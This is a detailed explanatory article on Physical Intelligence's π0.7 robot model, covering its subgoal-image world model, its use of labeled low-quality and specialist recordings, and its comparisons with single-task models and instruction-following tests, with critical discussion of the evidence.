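A person can follow the instruction "open the fridge door", but it leaves out most of what a robot arm has to do. It doesn't specify whether the gripper should take the handle near the top or in the middle, or from the front or the side. Operators in the training recordings will have done it in different ways.

Physical Intelligence can therefore add subgoal images to the prompt. These images show how the scene should look once the robot finishes the current step. A separate network, called the world model, generates them from the latest camera pictures and the subtask instruction. It makes one picture for the front camera and one for each wrist camera. The front view usually best shows what should happen to the objects, such as a door standing open, while the wrist views better show how the gripper should be placed, such as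 with two fingers closed around the middle of the handle.

The pictures show where a movement should end but not how to get there. If a bottle stands in front of a cup, a picture of the gripper holding the cup doesn't show whether the arm went around the bottle on the left or the right, so the action expert still has to determine the path.

### Finding the movement between two pictures

Suppose a wrist camera shows open fingers 10 cm from a fridge handle, and the subgoal image shows the same fingers closed around it. The robot should move its gripper forward 10 cm and close it. The network can predict this movement without having learned what a fridge is. Roboticists use the term inverse dynamics for the problem of finding the action that leads from one situation to another. Without the subgoal image, the network has to identify the right object from the instruction and choose a sensible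 grasp before it can predict the movement.

Physical Intelligence found that π0.7 trained much faster with subgoal images, so the company included them in only 25% of the training examples. This is probably because learning to act with a subgoal image is easier and needs fewer examples, and because a model that always had one would get little practice at following language instructions.

Using a separate network for the pictures also makes it easier to learn from video. A recording of a person opening a fridge contains no robot commands, but it shows what an open fridge looks like and how a hand holds the handle. The world model can learn from that, and π0.7 only has to find the movement that produces the scene in the picture.

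### A 14-billion-parameter picture generator

The company built the world model from BAGEL, an open-source network from ByteDance that can interpret and generate pictures. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, half in a part for understanding and half in a part for generating images (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*). Each token goes through only one part, but in every layer it can use information from both. ByteDance trained the network on text, pictures, web pages and video, and it could edit photographs and predict future video frames before anyone adapted it for robots.

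Physical Intelligence calls its version "lightweight", although the network has almost three times as many parameters as π0.7. The company trained it further on some of its robot recordings and on first-person videos of people doing tasks. It also added public image-editing and video collections so the network would keep what it had learned from the web.

For each training example, the network gets pictures from three cameras, a subtask instruction and the episode metadata. It has to predict what the same three cameras recorded in the last frame of that subtask. In symbols, training looks for the parameters *ψ* that make this average as small as possible:

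E[ *L*(*g*⋆, *g*ψ(*o*, *ℓ*, *m*)) ]

Here *o* stands for the current camera pictures, *ℓ* for the subtask instruction and *m* for the metadata. *g*ψ is the world model, and *g*⋆ is the set of real pictures from the end of the segment. E means the average over the training examples. *L* is the flow matching error, the same kind that trains the action expert, applied here to a compressed version of the pictures. (The company's report prints "max" in front of this formula, which would reward the worst possible pictures. This must be a slip.)

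The target is always the last frame of a segment, so each segment has to end at the right moment. If an annotator ends "open the fridge door" a second late, the last frame may show the gripper already reaching for the milk, and the world model learns to generate that picture for "open the fridge door". The company found that label quality, especially timing, had a large effect on the generated pictures, so it used only segments with particularly good labels.

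The world model runs each current picture through two encoders, one that extracts the meaning of the scene and one that preserves fine visual detail. The two encoders use slightly different picture sizes, but both divide a picture into a grid of 32 by 24 patches, or 768 tokens. The three current pictures, each encoded twice, and the three new pictures that the network is generating make up 6,912 of the nearly 10,000 tokens in the full sequence.

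### Getting used to bad pictures

If π0.7 had trained only with real future frames, it might have learned to rely on details that a generated picture gets wrong. It also has to handle goal pictures from different distances in the future. In a ten-second subtask, a picture of the end state is ten seconds ahead at the start and two seconds ahead by the eighth second.

The company therefore varied the pictures in training. It took 25% of the real frames from the end of the segment, which is also what the world model tries to predict, and the other 75% from a random moment in the next four seconds. It also had the world model generate many pictures and used these in place of real frames in additional training examples. The company doesn't give the ratio of real to generated pictures.

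Some mistakes in the generated pictures matter more than others. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robot in an earlier picture-guided system coped fairly well when the picture generator invented objects in the background. This suggests that the system's control network mostly used the position of the gripper and the target object. A picture with the fingers on the wrong side of a handle should therefore do more harm than one with an extra jar on the shelf. Unusual conditions can also make the pictures worse. *SVA-WAM* (2026), which describes another model that predicts subgoal images, reports that moving the camera or adding noise to its pictures made the predictions worse.

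### The loop on a working robot

When the company uses subgoal images, the software runs π0.7 as follows:

1. A person or the high-level policy supplies the first subtask, such as "open the air fryer".
2. The world model generates pictures of the finished subtask from the current camera pictures.
3. The software puts the task, subtask, pictures, metadata and control mode into the prompt, and π0.7 produces its first 50 movement commands.
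4. The robot carries out the commands one at a time. After every 15 or 25 of them, π0.7 starts on a new chunk.
5. If the subtask changes, or if four seconds have passed since the last pictures, the world model starts on new ones in the background. π0.7 uses the old ones until they are ready.

Generating a set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds on four Nvidia H100 chips, while π0.7 itself needs only one chip. The world model starts with noise and removes it in 25 steps, compared with five for the action expert. Each step also uses guidance to strengthen the influence of the instruction and the current pictures. To reach this speed, the company split the work across the four chips and did the largest calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

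In 1.25 seconds, a robot that carries out 50 commands per second completes about 62, and the UR5e, at 20 per second, completes 25. During this time the robot keeps moving with the old pictures in its prompt. If the subtask has just changed from "open the air fryer" to "pick up the sweet potato", the prompt can briefly combine the new words with a picture of an open air fryer.

The pictures are also slightly out of date when they arrive, because the world model made them from a view of the scene that is now 1.25 seconds old. By the time the next set replaces them, that view is more than five seconds old. This often doesn't matter, because π0.7 also gets current camera pictures and can correct its movements toward the same goal. But if the potato rolls across the counter, the subgoal image may show the gripper holding it where it used to be.

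Other teams have accepted similar delays. *PRIME W0* (2026), for instance, describes a later robot model that also receives generated subgoal images asynchronously, so the robot doesn't stop to wait for them. Pictures can also take much less computation. In *ForeAct*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated one in 0.33 seconds on a single H100, using a network that started from an image generator with 1.6 billion parameters. They made a picture only for the robot's head camera, because it shows the whole scene. π0.7's three pictures take 5 seconds of chip time (4 chips × 1.25 seconds), or about 1.7 seconds each, five times as much as theirs. The extra computation goes mainly to the two wrist views and a bigger network, which may do better with unfamiliar scenes.

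### SuSIE and the case for pictures

π0.7's pictures follow the design of SuSIE, the 2023 system that Black and colleagues built. Three of its developers, Kevin Black, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, later worked on π0.7. They started with InstructPix2Pix, a network that edits photographs according to written instructions, and treated a robot's next step as an edit to the current camera picture. They trained it further on about 45,000 robot recordings with written descriptions and 75,000 short videos of people handling objects. A second network then moved the arm toward the edited picture, without seeing the instruction at all. SuSIE made a new picture every 20 control steps, and Physical Intelligence chose its four-second interval to match.

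Black and colleagues also tried generating a whole video of the task for the robot to copy, but the frames were often inconsistent with one another, which made it harder for the network to control the arm. A single picture is easier to get right and leaves the details of the movement to the network.

They compared SuSIE with RT-2-X, a version of Google's 55-billion-parameter model trained on more than a million robot recordings. They also tested a network like SuSIE's controller that got a real photograph of the finished task instead of generated pictures of the next step. The success rates were:

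| Scene | SuSIE | RT-2-X | Photograph of the finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar surroundings and objects | 87% | 43% | 83% |
| Bell pepper, new background | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| New tabletop, some new objects | 88% | 75% | 78% |

The plastic bell pepper was light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper, so the robot had to position its fingers precisely. When the robot was given a photograph of the finished task, it had no instruction to misunderstand, but it still almost never picked up the pepper. It did much better with pictures of the steps along the way, so such pictures can help a robot grasp precisely as well as understand what to do.

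The video of people also helped. Without it, SuSIE's success rate fell from 50% to 30% with the pepper and from 88% to 80% in the scene with the new tabletop.

SuSIE's picture generator had no information about what the controller could do, so it could produce a plausible picture of a state the robot couldn't reach. Training on generated pictures gives π0.7 some protection by accustoming it to the world model's typical errors. But the company describes no feedback that would teach the world model which states the robot can reach.

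Unlike SuSIE's controller, π0.7 can use words and pictures together, and later work suggests that this works better than using either alone. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes a model that alternates between written reasoning and predicted pictures. On real robots, it succeeded 67% of the time with only the predicted picture and 69% with only a written subtask. The full model did far better than either, though it also had the additional reasoning.

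Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether adding pictures to words helps. They trained π0 on 11 tasks and got an average success rate of 46.5%. Written subtasks raised this to 57.1%, and subtasks with generated pictures raised it to 87.4%. However, the robot had recordings of these tasks, so the result is little evidence of how much pictures help with tasks that nobody has recorded. *CoT-WAM* (2026) offers a hint that pictures matter more in unfamiliar conditions. Leaving goal images out of the first stage of training lowered another robot model's score by 0.5 percentage points on a standard benchmark and by 4.75 points on a harder version of it.

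Physical Intelligence compared the same π0.7 network with and without pictures in the prompt, but mostly did not report the numbers. The pictures helped with oddly worded instructions, with coaching on kitchen appliances and with folding laundry on the UR5e, and they were critical for moving food from a microwave to a fridge. They made little difference in short new tasks such as scooping rice, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. Some of these tasks are hard to show in a still picture. For example, a fan looks much the same before and after someone spins it.

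## What was it trained on, and did poor data help?

Many of the recordings behind π0.7 are ones that robotics teams would normally throw away, such as failed attempts and slow, clumsy ones. Physical Intelligence reports that they improve the model as long as the prompt describes how each attempt went. The rest of the training data comes from a wide range of sources:

| Source | What the model can learn from it |
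|---|---|
| Demonstrations by teleoperators, in the company's own rooms and in real homes | How to do many tasks with one arm or two, on fixed and mobile robots |
| Tests of earlier models | Practiced movements from the best models, and mistakes from the others |
| Human corrections during those models' runs | How to recover when something goes wrong |
| Public robot datasets | How other laboratories' robots handle other objects |
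| First-person videos of people | How people handle things that the company's robots may never have touched |
| Web pictures and text | How to find objects, recognize their properties and answer questions about them |
| Videos with captions, from the web and from the company's robots | How to describe what happens over time |

Corrections are useful because demonstrations rarely show the situations that a model's own mistakes create. If a model leaves a cup half off a shelf, a person can take over, and the recording shows how to fix the mistake.

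The company says it trained both π0.7 and the world model on the videos of people, but it doesn't explain what π0.7 has to predict from them when they contain no robot commands.

A large part of the training data comes from arms like those on Physical Intelligence's small two-armed robot. The pair of UR5e arms that folded T-shirts is among the robots with the least data, according to the company's announcement.

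### Missing figures

Physical Intelligence doesn't disclose how many hours of recordings it used for π0.7, how many tasks they cover or how much came from each source. For π0, it gave a figure of about 10,000 hours. As of late October 2026, the company's list of posts included only one newer than π0.7's release, which announces the hosted service and is about customers training the company's models on their own data.

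Generalist AI, a rival, reported more than 270,000 hours of real-world data in a 2025 blog post cited by *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. The total had passed 500,000 hours by April 2026, according to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Without such a figure for π0.7, outsiders can't tell how much of its advantage over π0.6 comes from the new prompts and how much from more data.

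### Keeping the bad recordings

Brian Potter, who writes about construction and industry, says in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that, as he understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up being useful for training. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that developers also commonly discard the parts of a recording that led to a failure, give them less weight or replace them with corrected movements.

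Filtering can work well. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Cupid, a method that keeps the demonstrations that contribute most to a robot's success. In one test, it improved the success rate by 38% over training on all the demonstrations. But some of the demonstrations it kept looked worse than those chosen by rival methods. Adding a measure of visible quality to Cupid helped with mixed recordings but could do harm in other settings.

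So it is hard to know in advance which recordings to throw out. Kyle Vedder, one of π0.7's developers, writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that "everyone is still figuring out what 'data quality' means."

Physical Intelligence instead keeps and labels failed demonstrations, successful ones with many mistakes, and earlier models' attempts. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) argues that besides learning a way to do the task from successes, a robot can learn from failures which movements are likely to go wrong.

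How well labels work may depend on how much of a recording each one covers. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compared filtering, weighting and labeling, using the same data and amount of training for each. On average, labels in the prompt worked better when they rated an entire episode, while filtering worked better with ratings for short chunks of movement. For some models, the reverse was true. π0.7 combines labels for entire episodes with a mistake label for shorter segments.

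Physical Intelligence did leave out recordings of earlier models attempting any task it uses to test generalization, according to a footnote. Otherwise, an older model's attempts to load the air fryer could have become training examples for a task that π0.7 was supposed to do without any. The exclusion doesn't cover similar scenes in demonstrations or public datasets.

The company also trained a version of π0.7 without any recordings from tests of earlier models, and that version was worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. This doesn't show that failures help, because the recordings also include the specialists' successful attempts, which π0.7 can imitate.

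### Eight models for one laundry task

A more direct test used a single task: taking a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a laundry basket, folding it and putting it on a pile. The company rated human operators' recordings of this task by speed and fold quality. It then made four training sets, using the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and all of them. For each set, it trained two models from scratch, one with episode metadata in the prompt and one without.

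With metadata, the model kept improving as the training set grew, but without it, adding worse recordings could lower performance. The company plots these results but doesn't give the numbers in its text.

To see why the two might differ, take an invented set of 1,000 recordings. The best 300 score 5 for quality, the next 200 score 4, the next 300 score 3 and the last 200 score 2.

| Training set | Recordings | Average score | Share with a score of 5 |
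|---|---|---|---|
| Best 30% | 300 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Best 50% | 500 | 4.6 | 60% |
| Best 80% | 800 | 4.0 | 38% |
| All | 1,000 | 3.6 | 30% |

A model trained on the full set without quality labels imitates all the recordings, only 30% of which are top quality. With labels, the model can be prompted for a quality score of 5 and still learn how cloth behaves from the other 700 recordings.

The two models in each pair learned from the same recordings, so the labels are the most likely reason for the gap between them. Each larger set keeps the best 30% and adds recordings the company rated lower. If the labeled model still improves, it is probably learning something from them. They may show shirts in more awkward positions, or more ways to recover from a bad grasp, but the experiment can't show which of these matters.

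The result also doesn't show that a poor recording is as useful as a good one. To test that, the company would have needed to compare the full set with an equally large set of only top-rated recordings. The result is a good reason to keep old recordings, but not to collect new ones less carefully.

Some of the benefit may be speed, because engineers can prompt a model trained with metadata to work faster. When the company compared π0.7 with a version without metadata on laundry, espresso and box tasks, the gap was largest in throughput.

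The company trained only one model for each of the eight combinations of training set and prompt, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the pattern. The poor recordings were people's slow or untidy folds, so the test provides little evidence about failed attempts by robots. Labels may also be especially helpful for laundry, because people fold shirts in many ways and at very different speeds, while a task like pressing a button varies less.

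*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), from another team, found a similar pattern with a different method. It uses poor recordings only at the noise levels where they resemble good ones. For example, a shaky movement may still follow the right overall path, and under heavy noise a network can detect only that path. Results with this method kept improving as more poor data was added, while those from ordinary training on the combined data leveled off. On two real tasks, the method did up to 33% better than ordinary training.

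Adding data without such precautions can hurt performance. In the simulated kitchens of *RoboCasa365* (2026), models learned new tasks better after training on human demonstrations alone than after training on those demonstrations plus a large set of computer-generated ones.

### Removing the most varied recordings

The laundry test used a task that the model had been trained on. To test whether varied data helps with new tasks, Physical Intelligence removed the 20% of its robot data with the highest task diversity and trained a model on the rest. It trained another model after removing a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data.

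The company then tested these two models and the full π0.7 on some short tasks for which it had collected no data, chosen from a group that includes scooping rice, pressing down the plunger of a French press and spinning a desk fan. On every task tested, the model without the most varied data did significantly worse than the other two. The text again gives no numbers, and it doesn't say whether the full model did better than the one missing a random 20%.

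This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model got worse only because it had less data. But the most varied recordings may also have been the ones most similar to the test tasks. Suppose the company has 50 recordings of robots wiping small objects, and 45 of them are in the most varied fifth. Removing that fifth leaves 5, while removing a random fifth leaves about 40. The model trained without the most varied fifth might then fail to wipe a pair of headphones because it has seen hardly any wiping, however varied the rest of its data is.

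A stricter test would remove only varied recordings unrelated to the test tasks. If performance still fell, the loss of variety itself would be the likely cause. This distinction may not matter much to someone who just wants a useful robot, since one good reason to collect varied data is that some of it will probably resemble the robot's next job.

Physical Intelligence doesn't explain how it measured task diversity. If the most varied fifth of the data came mostly from real homes, for example, removing it would also remove unfamiliar rooms, unusual objects and perhaps the work of particular operators. The company acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer with certainty, because many factors affect performance and very large datasets are hard to divide cleanly.

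### What other teams found about variety

Google researchers ran a similar experiment with RT-1, the model before RT-2. They removed 25% of the tasks, which made up only 3% of the data. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that this hurt generalization as much as shrinking the dataset by up to 49%. It also describes BC-Z, a 2021 system trained on more than 100 tasks, which succeeded 44% of the time on 24 tasks it had seen no demonstrations of.

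More recent results are mixed. *MESA* (2026) gave π0 and π0.5 ten demonstrations of each of 736 additional tasks without increasing total computation. π0's success rate rose from 42.2% to 54.4% on one set of spatial tests but fell from 11.6% to 8.7% on another set, and π0.5 showed no significant change. *HubEgo-100K* cites a 2026 study by Long and colleagues that found no consistent gain from more varied scenes, objects or interactions when the number of video clips was held at 200,000.

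The MESA result contradicts Physical Intelligence's less directly than it might seem to. The additional tasks used the same verbs as the original ones with different objects, so the models had few new skills to recombine. Total computation was also fixed, so adding tasks meant less training on each recording.

Variety in skills and variety in surroundings can also have different effects. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) varied the two separately on the same robots. Varied scenes helped robots more than varied skills did with visual distractions, new objects and new surroundings. But the study didn't test robots on entirely new jobs, for which varied skills could well matter more.

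*Physical AI* calls for experiments that vary the amount and the diversity of data independently while keeping the training method fixed. Physical Intelligence separated diversity from quantity by removing equal amounts of data. But a new task usually brings new objects and often a new room, so the experiment probably changed tasks, objects and rooms together.

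## Can one general model match models trained for a single task?

Before π0.7, Physical Intelligence's most reliable robots ran a separate specialist model for each task. A model can only recombine skills it already has, so it matters whether one general model can learn many skills without getting worse at each.

According to Physical Intelligence, π0.7 does about as well as the company's single-task models on the tasks used to compare them, and is faster on two. It reached this level partly by imitating those models, because its training data includes recordings of single-task models performing tasks.

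### How the specialists practiced

The strongest specialists are the versions of π∗0.6 that the company trained with Recap, a reinforcement learning method. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and learns from how its attempts turn out. For each job, Physical Intelligence went through these steps:

1. Engineers fine-tuned a general model on demonstrations of the job. They had already trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many jobs.
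2. The robot attempted the job hundreds of times. People judged whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator took over to correct mistakes.
3. Engineers trained a second network, the value function, to estimate how many steps remained until the robot would finish.
4. Software used these estimates to label each movement as good or bad. It labeled all human corrections as good.
5. Engineers fine-tuned the general model again on all the data for the job, with the labels in the prompt. The robot then used the new version for another round of attempts, with a prompt that asked for good movements.

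The labels have to identify the movement that caused a problem, which may come well before the problem appears. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee grounds in an espresso machine. A robot that picks it up at a bad angle may struggle to insert it later, and the label has to mark the grasp as the mistake.

The value function can catch this. In the fine-tuning rounds, the software compares its estimates 50 steps apart, which is one second on these robots:

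advantage = steps left before − steps left after − 50

Suppose the value function estimates 400 remaining steps just before the grasp. If it estimates 350 a second later, the robot is on schedule and the advantage is 0. After an unusually good grasp, the estimate might be 330, making the advantage 20. After a crooked grasp, it might rise to 450, making the advantage −100, because the value function has learned that crooked grasps tend to cause delays or failures. Failed attempts also get a large penalty, which lowers the advantage of movements that make failure more likely.

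In these rounds, the company usually set the threshold for a good movement so that about 40% of the robot's attempts qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded often but worked slowly, only about 10% qualified.

This practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and varied laundry and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Physical Intelligence reports success rates above 90% for every job except varied laundry. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar centered and facing up, starting from a position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The T-shirt robot did worse when the company left out its own attempts and trained it only on demonstrations and corrections.

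### Four jobs, one model

Physical Intelligence then compared a single π0.7 network, without any fine-tuning, with the Recap specialist for each job:

| Job | What counts as success | π0.7's success rate | π0.7's throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item from a basket, folded and stacked | Similar | Similar |
| Hardest laundry item | A button-up shirt from a basket, folded and stacked | Similar | Higher |
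| Espresso | A double espresso, with all steps in order and the cup on its saucer | Similar | Similar |
| Box building | A flat box, folded correctly without major damage | Similar | Higher |

The company plots these results but doesn't give the numbers in its text. It shows throughput relative to the specialist's, so a value of 1.2 means 20% more successful completions per hour. A faster model can score above 1 without being more reliable.

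One general model reaching this level is impressive, since Physical Intelligence notes that fine-tuned models have often produced the best results. But π0.7's higher throughput doesn't show that general training is better than specialist training. The specialists are five months older, from November 2025, and for some jobs the company had stopped after two rounds of practice. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, so a third might have raised it further.

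π0.7 may also have had more help from its prompt. For dexterous tasks, the company uses guidance to exaggerate the effect of π0.7's labels. When it first tested the specialists, it left guidance off by default, and it doesn't say which setting it used for them in the new comparison. π0.7's short-term visual memory is a less likely explanation. *MEM* reports that adding memory to π0.6 left its performance about the same on dexterous jobs that don't require it.

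The two jobs where π0.7 was faster are also narrower than their names suggest. "Diverse laundry" covers 11 kinds of items, but the company measured performance only on button-up shirts. In the original Recap box test, the robot had to fold a box, attach a label and put the box in a crate within 600 seconds, and most failures came from running out of time. The scoring rules for π0.7 mention only folding the box.

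### Specialists that learned from demonstrations

For six other jobs, Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with versions of π0.6 that it had fine-tuned on demonstrations, without Recap. Three of the jobs came from a set of challenges in its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company originally completed those challenges by fine-tuning what was then its latest model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as playing chess, can be easier for machines than tasks people find easy, such as moving the chess pieces.

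| Job | Maximum points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter sandwich | 9 | Opening the jar, spreading, closing the sandwich, cutting it diagonally, tidying up |
| Inside-out T-shirt | 7 | Fetching the shirt, turning the torso and each sleeve, folding and placing it |
| Driving through a door | 3 | Opening a self-closing door, getting fully inside, not bumping the doorway |
| Slicing a zucchini | 3 | Picking up the knife, cutting thin and even slices, putting the knife back |
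| Peeling fruit and vegetables | 9 | Picking up the peeler, peeling, putting the food in a bowl, clearing the scraps |
| Replacing a trash bag | 12 | Getting the can out, removing the old bag, fitting a new one, putting the can back |

π0.7 closely matched the specialist on all six. But the company scored these jobs by task progress, which gives a robot two of the three zucchini points for hacking out uneven lumps, as long as it picks up the knife correctly and puts it back. Similar averages can therefore hide a difference in how often each model finishes the job.

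All of these jobs were in π0.7's training data. The company says the model does them "out of the box", meaning that nobody fine-tuned it for any particular job.

### Mugs, drawers and coffee beans

A third group of tests required the robot to remember what had already happened. It had to put three mugs on a coffee machine one after another, fetch an object hidden in a drawer, and put exactly two scoops of beans in a grinder. The specialists were versions of π0.6 with memory, fine-tuned for these tasks. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 matched or outperformed them, again without fine-tuning.

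Without memory, π0.6 had to guess in the tests for *MEM*. It chose the right one of four drawers about 25% of the time, and did no better than chance when deciding whether to add another scoop.

π0.7's scoring rules make such guessing look better than it is. The drawer task is worth four points, and only one is for opening the right drawer first. The others are for picking up the object, putting it on the table and closing the drawer. If the evaluators let the robot keep searching, one that opens drawers at random but otherwise does everything right averages 3.25 points, or 81%. The rules for the bean task list no deduction for a third scoop, although the robot is supposed to stop at two.

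Physical Intelligence doesn't explain how π0.7 remembers long enough to count scoops. Its camera frames cover only five seconds, which seems too short, while the specialists' extra training could extend their visual memory to almost a minute. The high-level policy may keep track in words, since it can use earlier subtask instructions to choose the next one.

### Copying the specialists

Physical Intelligence attributes much of π0.7's skill to what it calls a kind of distillation. In distillation, engineers train one model to imitate another. For π0.7, the aim was to combine the skills of several specialist models in one. Engineers often use distillation to get a smaller, cheaper model, but π0.7 is about the same size as each specialist.

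The company saved the specialists' attempts during practice and added the recordings to π0.7's training data, with the usual labels for speed, quality and mistakes. π0.7 learns to predict the specialists' movements just as it learns to predict a teleoperator's. It doesn't need the value function, because the recordings already contain the results of the practice.

The recordings from later rounds show the robot working quickly and recovering from its own mistakes. The data also includes the slower, clumsier attempts from early rounds, labeled to distinguish them.

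The labels may also explain how π0.7 can be faster than a specialist it copies. Suppose the specialist's successful attempts are spread evenly between 180 and 280 seconds, for an average of 230. π0.7's prompt specifies the 15th percentile of episode lengths, which would be 195 seconds here. If the model keeps to that pace and succeeds equally often, its throughput is about 18% higher than the specialist's, even though it has only copied movements that the specialist already made. The company's explanation, which could also be true, is that poor recordings expose the model to more situations and make it more robust.

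### Removing the recordings or the labels

Two other versions of π0.7 help test this account. The company trained one without recordings of earlier models and the other without episode metadata. Both did significantly worse than the full model on all four tasks from the Recap comparison.

The version without the recordings still had the human demonstrations and the full prompts. On T-shirts and espresso, the full model only matched the specialists, so this version, which did significantly worse, must have fallen short of them. Demonstrations and detailed prompts were therefore not enough to reach specialist level on those tasks. On button-up shirts and boxes, the full model had higher throughput than the specialists, so the weaker version might still have matched them.

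This is good evidence that π0.7 inherits skill from earlier models, but it doesn't show how much comes from the Recap specialists. The company removed the recordings of all its tests of earlier models, including ordinary models that had never practiced. A cleaner experiment would have removed only the specialists' attempts.

The version without metadata was trained on the specialists' recordings, but without labels to distinguish their best attempts from their worst. It also couldn't use guidance on the metadata, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of training with the labels from the benefit of amplifying their effect when the robot runs.

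Physical Intelligence concludes that the combination of test recordings and metadata is critical. Removing one at a time shows that each helps, but not how much they depend on each other. To measure that, the company would also need to test a version with neither. If the recordings improved the model much more with metadata than without it, the metadata would be what makes the recordings useful.

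### The cost of practice

π0.7 can replace several specialists on a working robot, but the company had to train those specialists first. For boxes, each of two rounds included 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, or 1,920 attempts in all. At the 600-second limit, that would be 320 hours of robot time. People also had to judge the attempts, take over when things went wrong and reset the scene. Each round of fine-tuning took another 200 hours or so on an H100 chip, averaged across the jobs.

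A company that wanted specialist-level performance on 30 chores might therefore still need 30 or more rounds of practice. It would end up with one network instead of 30, and could reuse the recordings to train the next general model. Practice on one job might also help with others, but Physical Intelligence tested the version trained without the recordings only on jobs that the specialists had practiced. The result therefore doesn't show whether hundreds of attempts at building boxes make a robot better at a job nobody has recorded.

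Physical Intelligence still supports task-specific training. In March 2026, a month before π0.7's release, it introduced a more efficient way for robots to practice delicate movements. The method trains a small additional network from minutes or hours of experience and leaves the large model unchanged. The company also lets customers of its hosted service fine-tune models for their own jobs.

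## Does it follow instructions in unfamiliar rooms and against its habits?

π0.7 followed instructions better than π0.5 and π0.6 in all three kinds of test that Physical Intelligence ran. The robots worked in unfamiliar rooms, responded to oddly worded requests and did familiar chores in reverse. In one of the reversed chores, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, words alone were not enough, and π0.7 also needed generated pictures of each step.

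### Why robots ignore instructions

Suppose that in every recording with a plate of food and a microwave, a robot puts the food in. A network can then predict the operator's next command from the picture alone. Learning to use the instruction "put the food in the microwave" would not improve its predictions. After training, "take the food out of the microwave" may therefore produce the same movement.

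Many robot recordings are like this, because operators tend to set up a scene and repeat one task in it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the problem with a formula from information theory:

*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*)

The left side measures how much information the instruction *ℓ* and the action *a* share beyond what the picture *v* already shows. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction remains for someone who has seen the picture. If a scene always goes with the same task, the right side is 0, so the left side must be 0. If 16 tasks are equally common in the scene, the right side is 4 bits, which leaves the network plenty to learn from the words.

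To see how much this matters, Lian and colleagues trained a model on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, without any instructions. They compared its success rates with those of a model that had them:

| LIBERO task set | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene has only one task. In the Goal set, the task in a scene with several bowls, a stove and a drawer could be to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, and the model without instructions could only guess which.

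π0.5 has this problem too. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested a version fine-tuned on LIBERO and found that it still completed 51.7% of the tasks when they left the instruction blank. When they asked for a new task in a familiar scene, it did the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. In one group of these tests, they removed the object that the old task used, and π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robot could often do what they asked once the familiar object was gone.

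Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same with real robots. When they asked for an object other than the usual one, π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of attempts and for the usual one in 80.8%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. The instruction had little influence on the arm even though the network had processed it.

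These researchers had fine-tuned π0.5 on narrow sets of tasks, which strengthens habits. Jiang and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, π0.5's internal representations of instructions were grouped mainly by the requested object. After fine-tuning, many of its layers grouped them by scene instead. π0.7 should be less prone to this, because the company trained it on a wide range of tasks and uses it without fine-tuning. Its subtask labels also pair views of the same room with many different instructions. But broad data contains habits too. For example, people nearly always put dirty dishes in the same kind of place.

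### Four kitchens and two bedrooms

For its broadest test, the company took robots to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It designed 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions leading to a particular goal. The robots had to tidy and rearrange things, use furniture and clean up spills. Many other tasks were possible in these rooms, so a robot that chose a task only from what it saw would usually choose the wrong one.

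Physical Intelligence measured the share of all instructions that the robot followed correctly. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. The company describes π0.7's overall success rate as high but doesn't give a number in the text.

The test combines new rooms with varied instructions, so it can't show which gave the older models more trouble. It was probably the instructions, since π0.5 could already do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. The test is also fairly small. One run through all 14 scenarios includes 42 to 84 instructions, so each instruction is worth one or two percentage points.

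A robot can also score well on single instructions and still leave many longer jobs unfinished. If it follows 90% of instructions and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a chain of three without a mistake 73% of the time, and a chain of six 53% of the time.

Nor does the score separate misunderstanding from clumsiness. A robot that reaches for the right cup and drops it fails, as does one that neatly puts away the wrong cup. *MESA* proposes a measure that separates them, the language following rate:

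*L* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

*S* is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the requested task, and *D* is the share in which it completes a different one. Suppose two robots each succeed 60% of the time. If the first drops things in all its other attempts, its rate is 60 / (60 + 0), or 100%. If the second does the wrong task in all its other attempts, its rate is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. The second robot's rate is lower because its failures come from not following the instruction rather than from trouble handling objects.

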